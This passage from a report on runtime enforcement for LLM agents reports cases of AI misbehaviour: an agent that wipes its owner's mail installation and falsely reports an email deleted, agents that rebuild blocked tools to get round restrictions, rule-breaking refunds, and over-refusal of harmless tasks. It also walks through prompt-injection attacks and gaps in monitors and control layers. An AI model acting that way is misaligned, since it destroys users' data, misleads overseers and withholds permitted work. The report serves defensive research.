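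*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider family of such designs, in which the guarded controller may even be a person. One such system keeps F-16s from hitting the ground, and its designers did not need to prove anything about pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

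Hobbs and colleagues point out that because the guarantee holds for any primary controller, engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change that controller. A bank with a verified enforcement layer could replace its model every six months and keep its guarantee about refund totals. It would still have to retest whatever the layer does not enforce, such as how well the agent judges complaints. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller.

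*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) applies a similar division to office agents. A company can keep editing an agent's tone and instructions in one part of the system, while a separate part carries out and records its actions under strict controls. This design also aims to let one part change without revalidating the other, though Xi does not claim a formal guarantee.

Machines that move need a backup controller because stopping is not always safe. If a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, no controller can prevent the crash. The safety mechanism must intervene while recovery is still possible, which limits what the complex controller may do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to loosen this limit for mobile robots by providing several backup controllers and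 choosing among them according to the situation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the backup in advance by adding runtime checks. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

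Refunds are easier to guard than aircraft because the software can refuse a payment and leave the ledger unchanged. Refusing is therefore a backup that always works for rules about what must never happen. It does not work for rules about what must happen, such as answering every complaint within a month, because software that refused everything would break them. Computer scientists call a requirement that nothing bad happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The proof below covers safety properties.

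### Why the invariant always holds

An invariant is a statement about the system's state that must stay true after every action. For the bank, the state is the ledger of fees and refunds, and one invariant is that the refunds on a fee never add up to more than the fee. Let s₀ be the state when the agent starts work and sₙ the state after its n-th proposal, and write I(s) for "the invariant is true in state s". The proof has three premises:

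1. I(s₀) is true.
2. The state changes only when the enforcement layer carries out a proposed action.
3. Before carrying out an action, the layer works out the state that would result, and it goes ahead only if the invariant is true in that state.

Suppose I(sₙ) is true and the model makes another proposal. If the layer refuses it, the state does not change, so I(sₙ₊₁) is true. If the layer accepts it, I(sₙ₊₁) is true by the third premise. Since the invariant is true at the start, it therefore remains true after any number of proposals.

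The conclusion holds whether the proposals come from an excellent model, a broken one or one following a fraudster's instructions, because none of the premises is about the model. The proof requires only a rule about the state and control over every way of changing it, so nobody has to list the tasks people might give the agent. This is the best answer to the objection that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose agent might do.

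*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a version of this theorem for a design in which several agents share one state. Each agent sees only the part of the state it needs and proposes changes to a "meta-agent". Despite its name, the meta-agent checks each proposal against a fixed list of invariants, and it sees the whole state. It handles one proposal at a time and records every decision in a permanent log, with the reason for each refusal, so an auditor can follow the system's history in order. Sterling notes that engineers at CashApp, a payments company, independently developed a nearly identical design for financial compliance.

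Sterling's proof holds for any sequence the language models produce, including those resulting from invented facts, prompt injection or deliberate sabotage. Because the meta-agent checks the state that would result, the proof also holds if the code that calculates that state contains mistakes. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix with the formal proofs, and Sterling caught errors in earlier drafts, but readers can check the short central argument above by hand. Sterling also warns that real software has bugs, and recommends an additional layer of monitoring around each agent.

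### The refund limits at work

Suppose the bank's European branch lets the agent refund only fees that the bank charged, up to €200 at a time and €5,000 a day in total. The day's refunds have reached €4,700 when the agent proposes five more.

| Proposed refund | Fee on the ledger? | Day's total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €35 for a duplicate overdraft fee | Yes | €4,735 | Pay |
| €240 for a loan arrangement fee | Yes | €4,975 | Refuse: over €200 |
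| €60 for a card fee | No | €4,795 | Refuse: no such fee |
| €180 for a foreign transfer fee | Yes | €4,915 | Pay |
| €90 for a late-payment fee | Yes | €5,005 | Refuse: over €5,000 in a day |

Even a persuasive explanation from the agent would not change how the software handles the €60 request, because the software reads only the amount, the account and the fee record.

Even if the model went completely wrong, the bank would pay out at most €5,000 that day, and all of it would go to customers who had paid fees. The bank could tell an examiner this without having tested the model. The limit holds even if fraudsters discover a wording that works every time, unlike the earlier estimate from 3,000 test complaints, which held only while new complaints resembled the old ones.

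The limit is also very loose, since €5,000 a day comes to about €1.8 million a year. To decide whether to use the agent, the bank needs both this enforced maximum and an estimate, from testing, of what the agent will normally cost.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee fails if any part of the system can change the ledger or send money without going through the checks, or if the checks stop running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the second problem in Simplex, where the decision module and the simple controller must both run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection. The bank should therefore set up its payment system so that no refund can leave while the checking software is down.

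The software must also work from a correct record of the state. If the ledger shows a fee that the bank never charged, the software will allow a refund. Sterling gives an example from Arizona's public health insurance programme, which limits how many detailed drug tests it pays for. It covers up to three tests in 90 days for a patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, and up to one every seven days for a patient who has gone 30 days or fewer.

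In the example, a patient with more than 90 days has a detailed test on 23 March, which is negative. On 26 March, a quicker test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm it. The programme will not pay for this test, because the positive result has just moved the patient into the lowest group. A billing agent that applied the rule correctly to the outdated record would calculate that the programme will pay, because this is only the second detailed test in 90 days. Sterling's meta-agent avoids the mistake because it has access to the clinical, laboratory and billing records together.

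Checking an action and carrying it out must also happen as a single step. Suppose the day's refunds stand at €4,700 and two copies of the agent each propose a €200 refund at once. Both checks read €4,700, calculate a new total of €4,900 and approve the refund. The bank pays both, and the total reaches €5,100. With 20 copies, it could reach €8,700. Each check was correct for the total it read, but that total was out of date by the time the bank paid. Database engineers call this problem write skew, and Sterling describes a case in which one agent spends $45,000 of a $100,000 budget while another spends $60,000.

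The second check should wait until the first refund is on the ledger. It then reads a total of €4,900, calculates that another refund would bring it to €5,100, and refuses. Databases can do this by treating the check and the new entry as one indivisible, or "atomic", operation. A payment through an outside network cannot be part of that operation, but the bank can deduct €200 from the day's allowance before sending the money. If the network does not confirm the payment, the deduction should stay in place until someone finds out whether it went through. The bank may then refuse a refund that would have been within the limit, but it will not exceed the limit.

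Finally, the rules must match what the bank wants, because, as Sterling acknowledges, a system will enforce a badly written invariant as reliably as a good one. The software refused to refund the €240 arrangement fee in one payment, but it would pay two refunds of €120 on the same fee if the agent proposed them on another day. If the bank wanted an employee to review every large refund, it should have limited the total refunded on each fee.

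Sterling tries to reduce such mistakes by starting from an ontology, a structured description of the things, events and roles in a field. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model derives the invariants from it. Someone can then follow a patient's case from beginning to end, looking for changes that should be impossible but that no invariant blocks. This review is sensible, but like hazard analysis, it depends on a person noticing what is missing.

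An assessor would also need evidence that the code matches the design. Anderson asked for both a proof that the design is secure and a demonstration that the finished system conforms to it. Now that AI models can write proofs about conventional software, a bank may also be able to afford a formal proof that the code matches the design, at least for a short program that checks refunds.

### Rules on tool calls

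The simplest enforcement layers check each request to use a tool. Xi describes Progent, in which the rules refer to the tool's name and the values the model supplies, such as a refund amount. If someone updates the rules, Progent accepts a narrower permission automatically but requires approval for a broader one. In AgentSpec, another system in Xi's survey, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider or substitute a safer action.

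Such rules are easy to read and test. A rule that checks each call separately can enforce the €200 limit, but the €5,000 limit requires a running total shared by all copies of the agent.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can write rules that suit every use of a general-purpose model. For example, a guard on a text-rewriting model may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker improving an essay from a student disguising plagiarism. They therefore recommend that model developers provide interfaces for companies to attach checks for their own applications.

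### Permissions that expire

Many agents hold credentials that stay valid for a whole session. If an agent with access to a payment system reads a malicious document, it may still be able to pay anyone long after finishing the task that required the access. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that instead gives the agent a separate permission for each action. AgentCap builds on the capability, an old idea in computer security that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object.

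Before using a tool, an agent states the action and its purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks the request and, if it passes, issues a digitally signed token for that agent, action and session. The agent presents the token with its call, and a separate gateway verifies it before passing the call to the tool. In the sample policy for a bank, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, so another payment needs a new request. The agent must already hold a valid permission to read the account balance.

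In AgentCap, an agent can pass a permission on to a helper agent, but only for the same action on the same resource, with no more time or calls than the original and less scope to delegate further. AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused request or other anomaly. With the default settings, an agent loses permission to change anything after two anomalies in a row and loses all permissions after three.

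The policy can contain mistakes, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao provide a program that checks it before use. The program looks for dangerous combinations, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out, and for rules that make a legitimate task impossible. In their own banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain.

Two features of the design limit what a bank could claim for it. The model supplies the stated purpose, so the purpose is not evidence of good intentions. The sample payment permission limits the number of calls but not the amount of money, so the bank would still need its check on the daily total.

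### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs defend against prompt injection by restricting what untrusted text can influence. In AgentCap, a bank can mark the recipient of a payment as a protected value. The software then blocks any payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read. The payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient in the original request.

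Xi describes two systems that apply the idea more broadly. Fides labels messages and tool results by how confidential and how trustworthy they are, and checks the labels before any consequential action. CaMeL works out the sequence of steps from the user's trusted request and runs it in a special interpreter. Text the agent retrieves along the way may supply information for a step but cannot change the sequence.

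The refund agent needs some adaptation, because the customer who makes the request also writes the untrusted text. The bank could derive the steps from its own instructions, which are to look up the account, compare the charges with the fee schedule and propose a refund or a refusal. The complaint could then affect which fee the agent examines, but the account number would always come from the ledger. A hidden instruction to pay someone else would have no effect. A false story about why the fee was unfair might still succeed, because the model has to judge the story. The bank also has to decide which sources to trust, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot correct a mistake in that decision.

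### Fixed workflows

A bank can go further and let conventional software determine every step, using the model only for the part that requires language. The software retrieves the transactions and the fee schedule. The model reads the complaint and returns one of a few answers, such as "duplicate charge", "fee not in the schedule" or "something else". The software then checks the claim against the ledger and calculates any refund. The model has no tools, so the worst it can do is choose the wrong answer, and an assessor can work out the consequences of each possible answer.

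Developers can avoid designing the workflow from scratch by using progressive crystallization, a method Xi mentions. An agent first explores how to do a task, and the process gradually becomes a fixed, cheaper workflow. The bank might find that most complaints follow the same four steps and turn those steps into ordinary code.

Fixed workflows allow very strong guarantees, but they remove most of what makes an agent general-purpose. For example, a customer whose problem fits none of the predefined categories has to wait for an employee.

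### Human approval

Some actions are too consequential for software to approve, but forbidding them outright would block legitimate cases. Closing an account, for example, may be right or wrong depending on the case, and the bank cannot take back a letter that reveals a customer's debts. The enforcement layer can hold such actions until an employee decides whether to allow them.

In Sterling's design, a proposal that fails certain checks goes into a queue for a human supervisor. The formal proof assumes that all other activity stops until the supervisor decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. The supervisor also has the authority to break an invariant. The guarantee therefore holds only if the supervisor's decisions preserve the invariants, which the proof cannot ensure.

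A bank could give its employees less power than this. An employee's approval might lift the €200 limit for one refund while the software still checked the fee record and the daily total. Neither the agent nor the employee could then refund a fee the bank never charged.

Approval also takes up people's attention. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely, so an employee who sees hundreds of sound proposals a day may well approve a bad one. The bank should send employees only the cases where their judgement matters, and it can use weaker checks to select those cases.

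Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the guarantee. The limitation system is useful because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. The bank's €5,000 limit is like the shutdown system because it is also disruptive, making honest customers wait once the day's refunds reach it. An alert at €3,000, or a second model that flags doubtful complaints, could bring in an employee earlier. The second model would need no guarantee, because the limit would hold even if the model missed every bad complaint.

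## How much capability survives the restrictions?

Restrictions can block or delay useful actions, as when the €5,000 daily limit at the bank's European branch makes honest customers wait. Enforcing them also takes time and computing power, and someone has to write the rules. Several research teams have measured these drawbacks by giving an agent the same tasks with and without enforcement.

### Checks on narrow agents

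Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrails" for checks that ordinary code performs. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, looking for rules that someone could verify. Of these, 49 stated no rules, and another 19 gave only broad goals, such as telling the agent not to do anything "unsafe" without defining the word. These two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only five benchmarks stated verifiable rules for everything an agent did, and all five were for narrow agents.

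The team then examined policies for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so language models drafted one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. The share was highest for the car assistant (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

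Most of the remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. Rewording can make some of them enforceable, but the new rules may be cruder. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with the word "compensation". A customer who wrote "I want my money back" would then get no offer.

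Finally, they ran the agents with and without checks for the enforceable rules. The agents had the full policy in their prompts both times.

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
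| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run could break these rules, because the software rejected every call that would have done so. Task success rose in all four comparisons, although with only 50 airline tasks, the gains there could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. An agent that tries a forbidden action learns which rule it broke and can try something else, whereas an unchecked agent finishes with the wrong result.

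The tests also favour enforcement because some of the airline's customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and blocking those refunds helps the agent give the right answer. Enforcement might reduce the agent's success at a business that often makes justified exceptions to its own rules.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern with Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Before each tool call, a logic solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the agent's history. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on 115 retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on 50 airline tasks. These scores count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy, so they leave out anything the unrestricted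 agent achieved by breaking it.

In one of the retail tests, a customer had paid by credit card but wanted the refund sent to PayPal. The unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its prompt contained a rule against doing so. The bank has almost the same refund rule and could enforce it by comparing two account numbers.

Enforcement sometimes reduces success. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) applied their trigger-and-response rules to an agent that controls a robotic arm in household tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the safety result is weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar hazards.

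How much capability survives also depends on how the restrictions are enforced. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 53% of the retail tasks with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec and 26% with no restrictions. On the airline tasks, it completed 39% with AgentSpec and 36% with Agent-C.

Results for two related systems are harder to compare. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for Progent, which restricts individual tool calls, as "utility largely maintained". VeriGuard formally verifies a policy before the agent starts work. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, it brings successful attacks close to zero, but an agent that refused every request would do equally well on that measure.

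Relying on the prompt alone has drawbacks too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt, still made forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them. It also refused about 9% of harmless requests, compared with none without the policy.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is more restrictive because it fixes the agent's steps in advance. One language model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that a custom interpreter runs. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text.

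Suppose a manager at the bank asks the agent to email Julie a summary of the day's complaints. The program fetches the complaints, has the second model summarise them and sends the result to Julie. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that value inherits the labels, so the summary carries those of the complaints. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the summary's labels against the bank's policy, which might forbid sending customers' data outside the complaints team. An instruction hidden in a complaint could distort the summary but could not make the program send a second email.

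*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with only allowing or forbidding email, which cannot stop sensitive data from leaving in a plausible message. It also criticises the choice of Python, because the language's flexibility makes it hard to trace how information flows through a program. The interpreter can miss some of these flows. For example, if untrusted text determines which branch of a program runs, a value set in that branch may keep its trusted label.

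*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that is commonly used to test such defences. It has 97 user tasks and 70 tools in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel environments, and it also includes attempts to divert the agent through text it reads. Davidovich and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original evaluation, task success fell by several percentage points and the agent used 2.8 times as many tokens.

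In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator, which barely changed the difficulty for unprotected agents. They also used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

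| Model | AgentDojo tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 54% | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 76% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 13% | 64% | 21% |

On average, CaMeL cut the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The tests included no rules about where data could go, so the loss of capability comes only from planning in advance. A bank that added such rules might lose more capability.

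Most failures occurred because the program could not respond to something the agent learned while running it. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that call. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued unchanged. CaMeL handles requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" especially poorly, because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read.

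Stronger models tend to lose less capability under the restrictions. On the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4.1 lost 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost 13, but Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 on AssetOpsBench. Fable 5 also refused many harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success fell only from 91% to 84%. A better model can probably anticipate more outcomes when it writes the program, but no model can plan in detail for a list it has not seen.

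The benefit of CaMeL may shrink as well, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. An organisation that needs a guarantee would still have reason to accept the lower success rate.

### Agents with broader tasks

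Most of this evidence concerns agents with one job or a small set of tools. Even in AgentDojo, an agent has at most 28 tools in any one environment and finishes most tasks within five steps. Two studies from the second half of 2026 examine agents that are closer to general-purpose.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a broad agent's permissions should depend on the request. Sending money is right when the user asks the agent to pay a refund, but it is theft when the user asks for a summary of an inbox. The system, developed at Google, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives only the request and the tool documentation, so text the agent reads later cannot influence the policy. Conventional software then enforces the policy.

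If the user asks the agent to "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the invoices first, and then allow one payment to Acme for an amount on one of them. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, the policy at first allows it only to fetch the list, and Sapien writes the rest of the policy once the agent has fetched it. This lets Sapien handle a kind of request that CaMeL cannot, but anyone who can edit the list can influence what the agent may do.

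Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks often take dozens of steps and involve more than 600 tools. On AgentDojo, Sapien agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 4% of its unrestricted success rate. On a sample of 20 tasks across four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

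Most of the capability survived, but the protection was weaker on the broader tasks. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. Under that assumption, the policy prevented the harm in 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 65% on the full Toolathlon set. A simple list of permitted tools stopped 32% of the Toolathlon attacks.

Most of the remaining attacks altered the content of work the user had requested. One test attack aimed to change a rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of a job candidate's interview feedback. Code can check that the agent writes to the right file, but it cannot reliably check whether the summary is honest. Sapien can use a language model to compare the summary with its sources, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

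The researchers also removed one of the most general tools, which runs arbitrary Python code, from every agent, restricted or not. They did this because a rule about the tool's inputs could not establish what a program would do. The comparison therefore does not measure any capability the agents lost with that tool.

Davidovich and colleagues placed 12 coding agents under restrictions that many companies already use on their computers. The agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved websites and could write files only in certain places. These limits apply to any task, so nobody has to predict what the agent will be asked to do. But they are too coarse to stop an agent from deleting the wrong file in a folder where it is allowed to write.

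Under the strictest settings, every agent's success rate on 89 tasks fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required forbidden actions. On the other 82, the drop was 2.4 to 13.5 points.

A company can partly predict these losses by replaying known solutions under the restrictions before it deploys an agent. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, average success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The agents found out about the restrictions only when an action failed. Clearer error messages might have helped, as they apparently did for the airline agent, but the experiment did not test this.

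Both studies suggest that a broad agent can keep much of its ability when rules are enforced, but neither used rules as complete and specific as those a bank could write for refunds. The coding agents had reliable limits that were not tailored to the user's purpose. Sapien's rules did reflect that purpose, but a model had to write them.

### Delay and computing costs

Checks written in ordinary code are very fast. Wang and colleagues measured delays of milliseconds, and Sapien's simple checks took less than a millisecond per step. Enforcement becomes slow when it involves a language model. *VIGIL* (2026) reports an average delay of 4.38 seconds per run for a system that checks agents against written instructions, and 92.5% of that time was spent on one model call that translated the instructions into formal rules.

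With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C, which may make the model generate a call several times, took 44% longer than an unrestricted agent. Sapien increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, mainly because a model had to write the policy. The proportional delay was usually larger on AgentDojo's short tasks, where the average time ranged from 12 to 62 seconds without Sapien and from 66 to 144 seconds with it, depending on the model.

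Restrictions can also make the agent itself do more work. Under the strictest settings, the average cost of a coding task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. In a closer study of two tasks with another model, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code.

A second model that checks the first can also be expensive. *PolicyGuide* (2026) puts the cost of one such checker at $0.34 to $0.56 per customer service task. At that price, checking the bank's 100,000 complaints a year would cost $34,000 to $56,000. After a clean test on 3,000 complaints, wrong refunds might cost the bank only $5,000. The checker could still be worth its cost where reliability is poor. In telecoms support, it raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts by 42 percentage points. In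 retail, the gain was only 2 points and could have been due to chance.

### The work of writing rules

Someone also has to turn a company's policies into rules, and the amount of work depends on how many situations each rule can cover. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 750 risky coding scenarios and 12 for 250 household ones. A single rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 of the household scenarios. *ProbGuard* (2025) still criticises AgentSpec because its handwritten rules require expert knowledge and have to be adapted to each kind of task.

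Expertise can be harder to find than programming time. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical rules, such as which dosage units suit particular drugs, because they had no medical expert to supply the details. The bank's staff already know its fee rules, so the refund agent should need much less new work.

Language models can draft the rules, but their mistakes can block useful actions or let risky ones through. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write rules for AgentSpec. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code in the test, but some protected only the files named in its examples and missed similar ones. For the household agent, o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the agent from watering a plant. Newer models may write better rules, and Sapien's results suggest that they can already write useful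 ones for many different tasks.

For a narrow agent, an expert can correct the drafts once and use the finished rules for every customer. Sapien writes a new policy for every request, and nobody reviews it before the agent starts work. The reasoning behind the invariant proof can still apply to the limits in that policy, because conventional software enforces them whatever the agent proposes. But a language model decides which limits to include. About one in six of the Toolathlon attacks that got past Sapien succeeded because that model wrote a looser policy than it could have.

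## What do enforced restrictions leave unguaranteed?

Employees can write and check the bank's refund limits, whereas Sapien depends on a model to write its limits. Even so, the agent could obey every limit and refund the wrong complaint. Suppose two customers dispute a $35 fee on the same day. The bank charged the first customer twice, while the second regrets going overdrawn. If the agent pays the second customer and rejects the first, the refund will still pass the software's checks, because the fee is real, the account is right and the total is within the daily limit.

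Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules software can enforce when it must decide on each action before it takes effect. Such software can enforce a spending cap, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, because it can track the relevant facts exactly. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder because something has to recognise personal data. Any fallible method will miss some cases or block some harmless emails, and with the same information it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. The software cannot enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", because that rule requires something to happen rather than forbidding it.

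The merit of a complaint is like personal data in this respect. The bank can limit its losses, but it cannot guarantee that any particular customer will get the right decision, so it should let customers appeal to an employee.

Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that an agent completes its task correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one customer service study in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. However, Hong and colleagues found that task success rose when they added checks. Their checks covered every rule that code could enforce, which may have left fewer unsafe routes.

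### Duties that resist exact rules

The lawyers Rees Davies and Perriment (2026) describe an employee at a payments company who is signing up a new customer. The paperwork is in order, but the customer's answers do not quite match it. No procedure requires the employee to stop, but they do because they can imagine the consequences. Rees Davies and Perriment argue that technical controls do not replace this kind of judgement. Financial advice raises the same difficulty, since its suitability depends on what the customer needs and understands.

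Fair treatment is also difficult to guarantee because it depends on how decisions compare with each other. Refusing a refund may be reasonable, but refusing one customer and paying another with the same claim is unfair, and a check on each payment would pass both decisions. Employees could compare refusal rates between groups of customers every month, but they would find the unfairness only after it had happened.

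Rees Davies and Perriment suggest treating an agent like the holder of a corporate card, with a spending limit, permitted categories, an expiry date and a named person who authorised it. The company then knows how much it could lose. These restrictions do not ensure that the agent's purchases are sensible, but companies accept the same risk with employees who hold cards.

If a company uses a model to turn its broader duties into exact rules, someone has to check the result. On one benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning, though newer models may do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) finds that existing systems typically leave the translation to a model without validating it, even though their guarantees depend on the policy being correct.

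### Facts that an AI supplied

Rules can also fail when the facts they rely on are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a conventional guard that uses the same AI-built model of the world as the system it guards. Engineers may verify the guard's logic, but they cannot assure its decisions, because an error in that model affects both the guard and the system.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this problem for software tools. A language model read each tool's description and labelled what the tool could do, such as spend money or delete something. Ordinary code then applied the user's rules to the labels. When a rule banned a category outright, 14% of the tools that belonged in it got through because the model had labelled them wrongly. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the system then stopped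 or queried 7% of harmless tools, up from 4%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones may be lower.

An agent's account of its own actions is especially unreliable. Rees Davies and Perriment recount an experiment from February 2026 in which someone asked an agent to delete an email it had no tool to delete. The agent wiped its owner's mail installation and reported that the email was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

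The enforcement layer should therefore read facts from the systems that hold them, as the refund software reads the ledger. Where only an AI can supply a fact, a guard that relies on that fact can still reduce how often the final safeguard has to act, as a nuclear plant's limitation system does.

### Harm that builds up

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every step looks acceptable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but the email would break the user's instruction.

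Software can catch this if it records where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks when an agent reads the raw rows and marks any file the agent writes afterwards as derived from them. With a small open model, the monitor cut attack runs that did harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. In a separate test, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps.

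*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simpler method, which uses a list of action pairs that an agent may not combine within one session. For example, an agent that has read customer records could no longer email outsiders. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof assumes that the list is complete, so someone must first have thought of every forbidden outcome. The method also tracks actions only within one session, so an agent that can save data in one session and send it in the next may evade the restriction.

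Several agents can also do things together that none of them could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that separate safety checks on two agents do not guarantee the safety of the pair. At the bank, one agent might be able to read customer records but not contact outsiders, while another has the reverse permissions. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of agents. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can recognise every dangerous program an agent might write. However, the bank does not need to recognise a dangerous program if it can block the program's effect. A program without network access cannot send records out, whatever it computes. The bank can apply one set of such limits to all its own agents together, but it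 does not control the agents its customers use.

### How well people review requests

Many designs ask a person to decide the cases that software cannot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this approach in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

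An automated AI-based check blocked 89% of the same commands but let the rest through, so it provides no guarantee either. These results come from a company's study of its own product, and people working in a test environment may take less care than they would with their own files. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Better information helps reviewers. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Each person used one of four displays.

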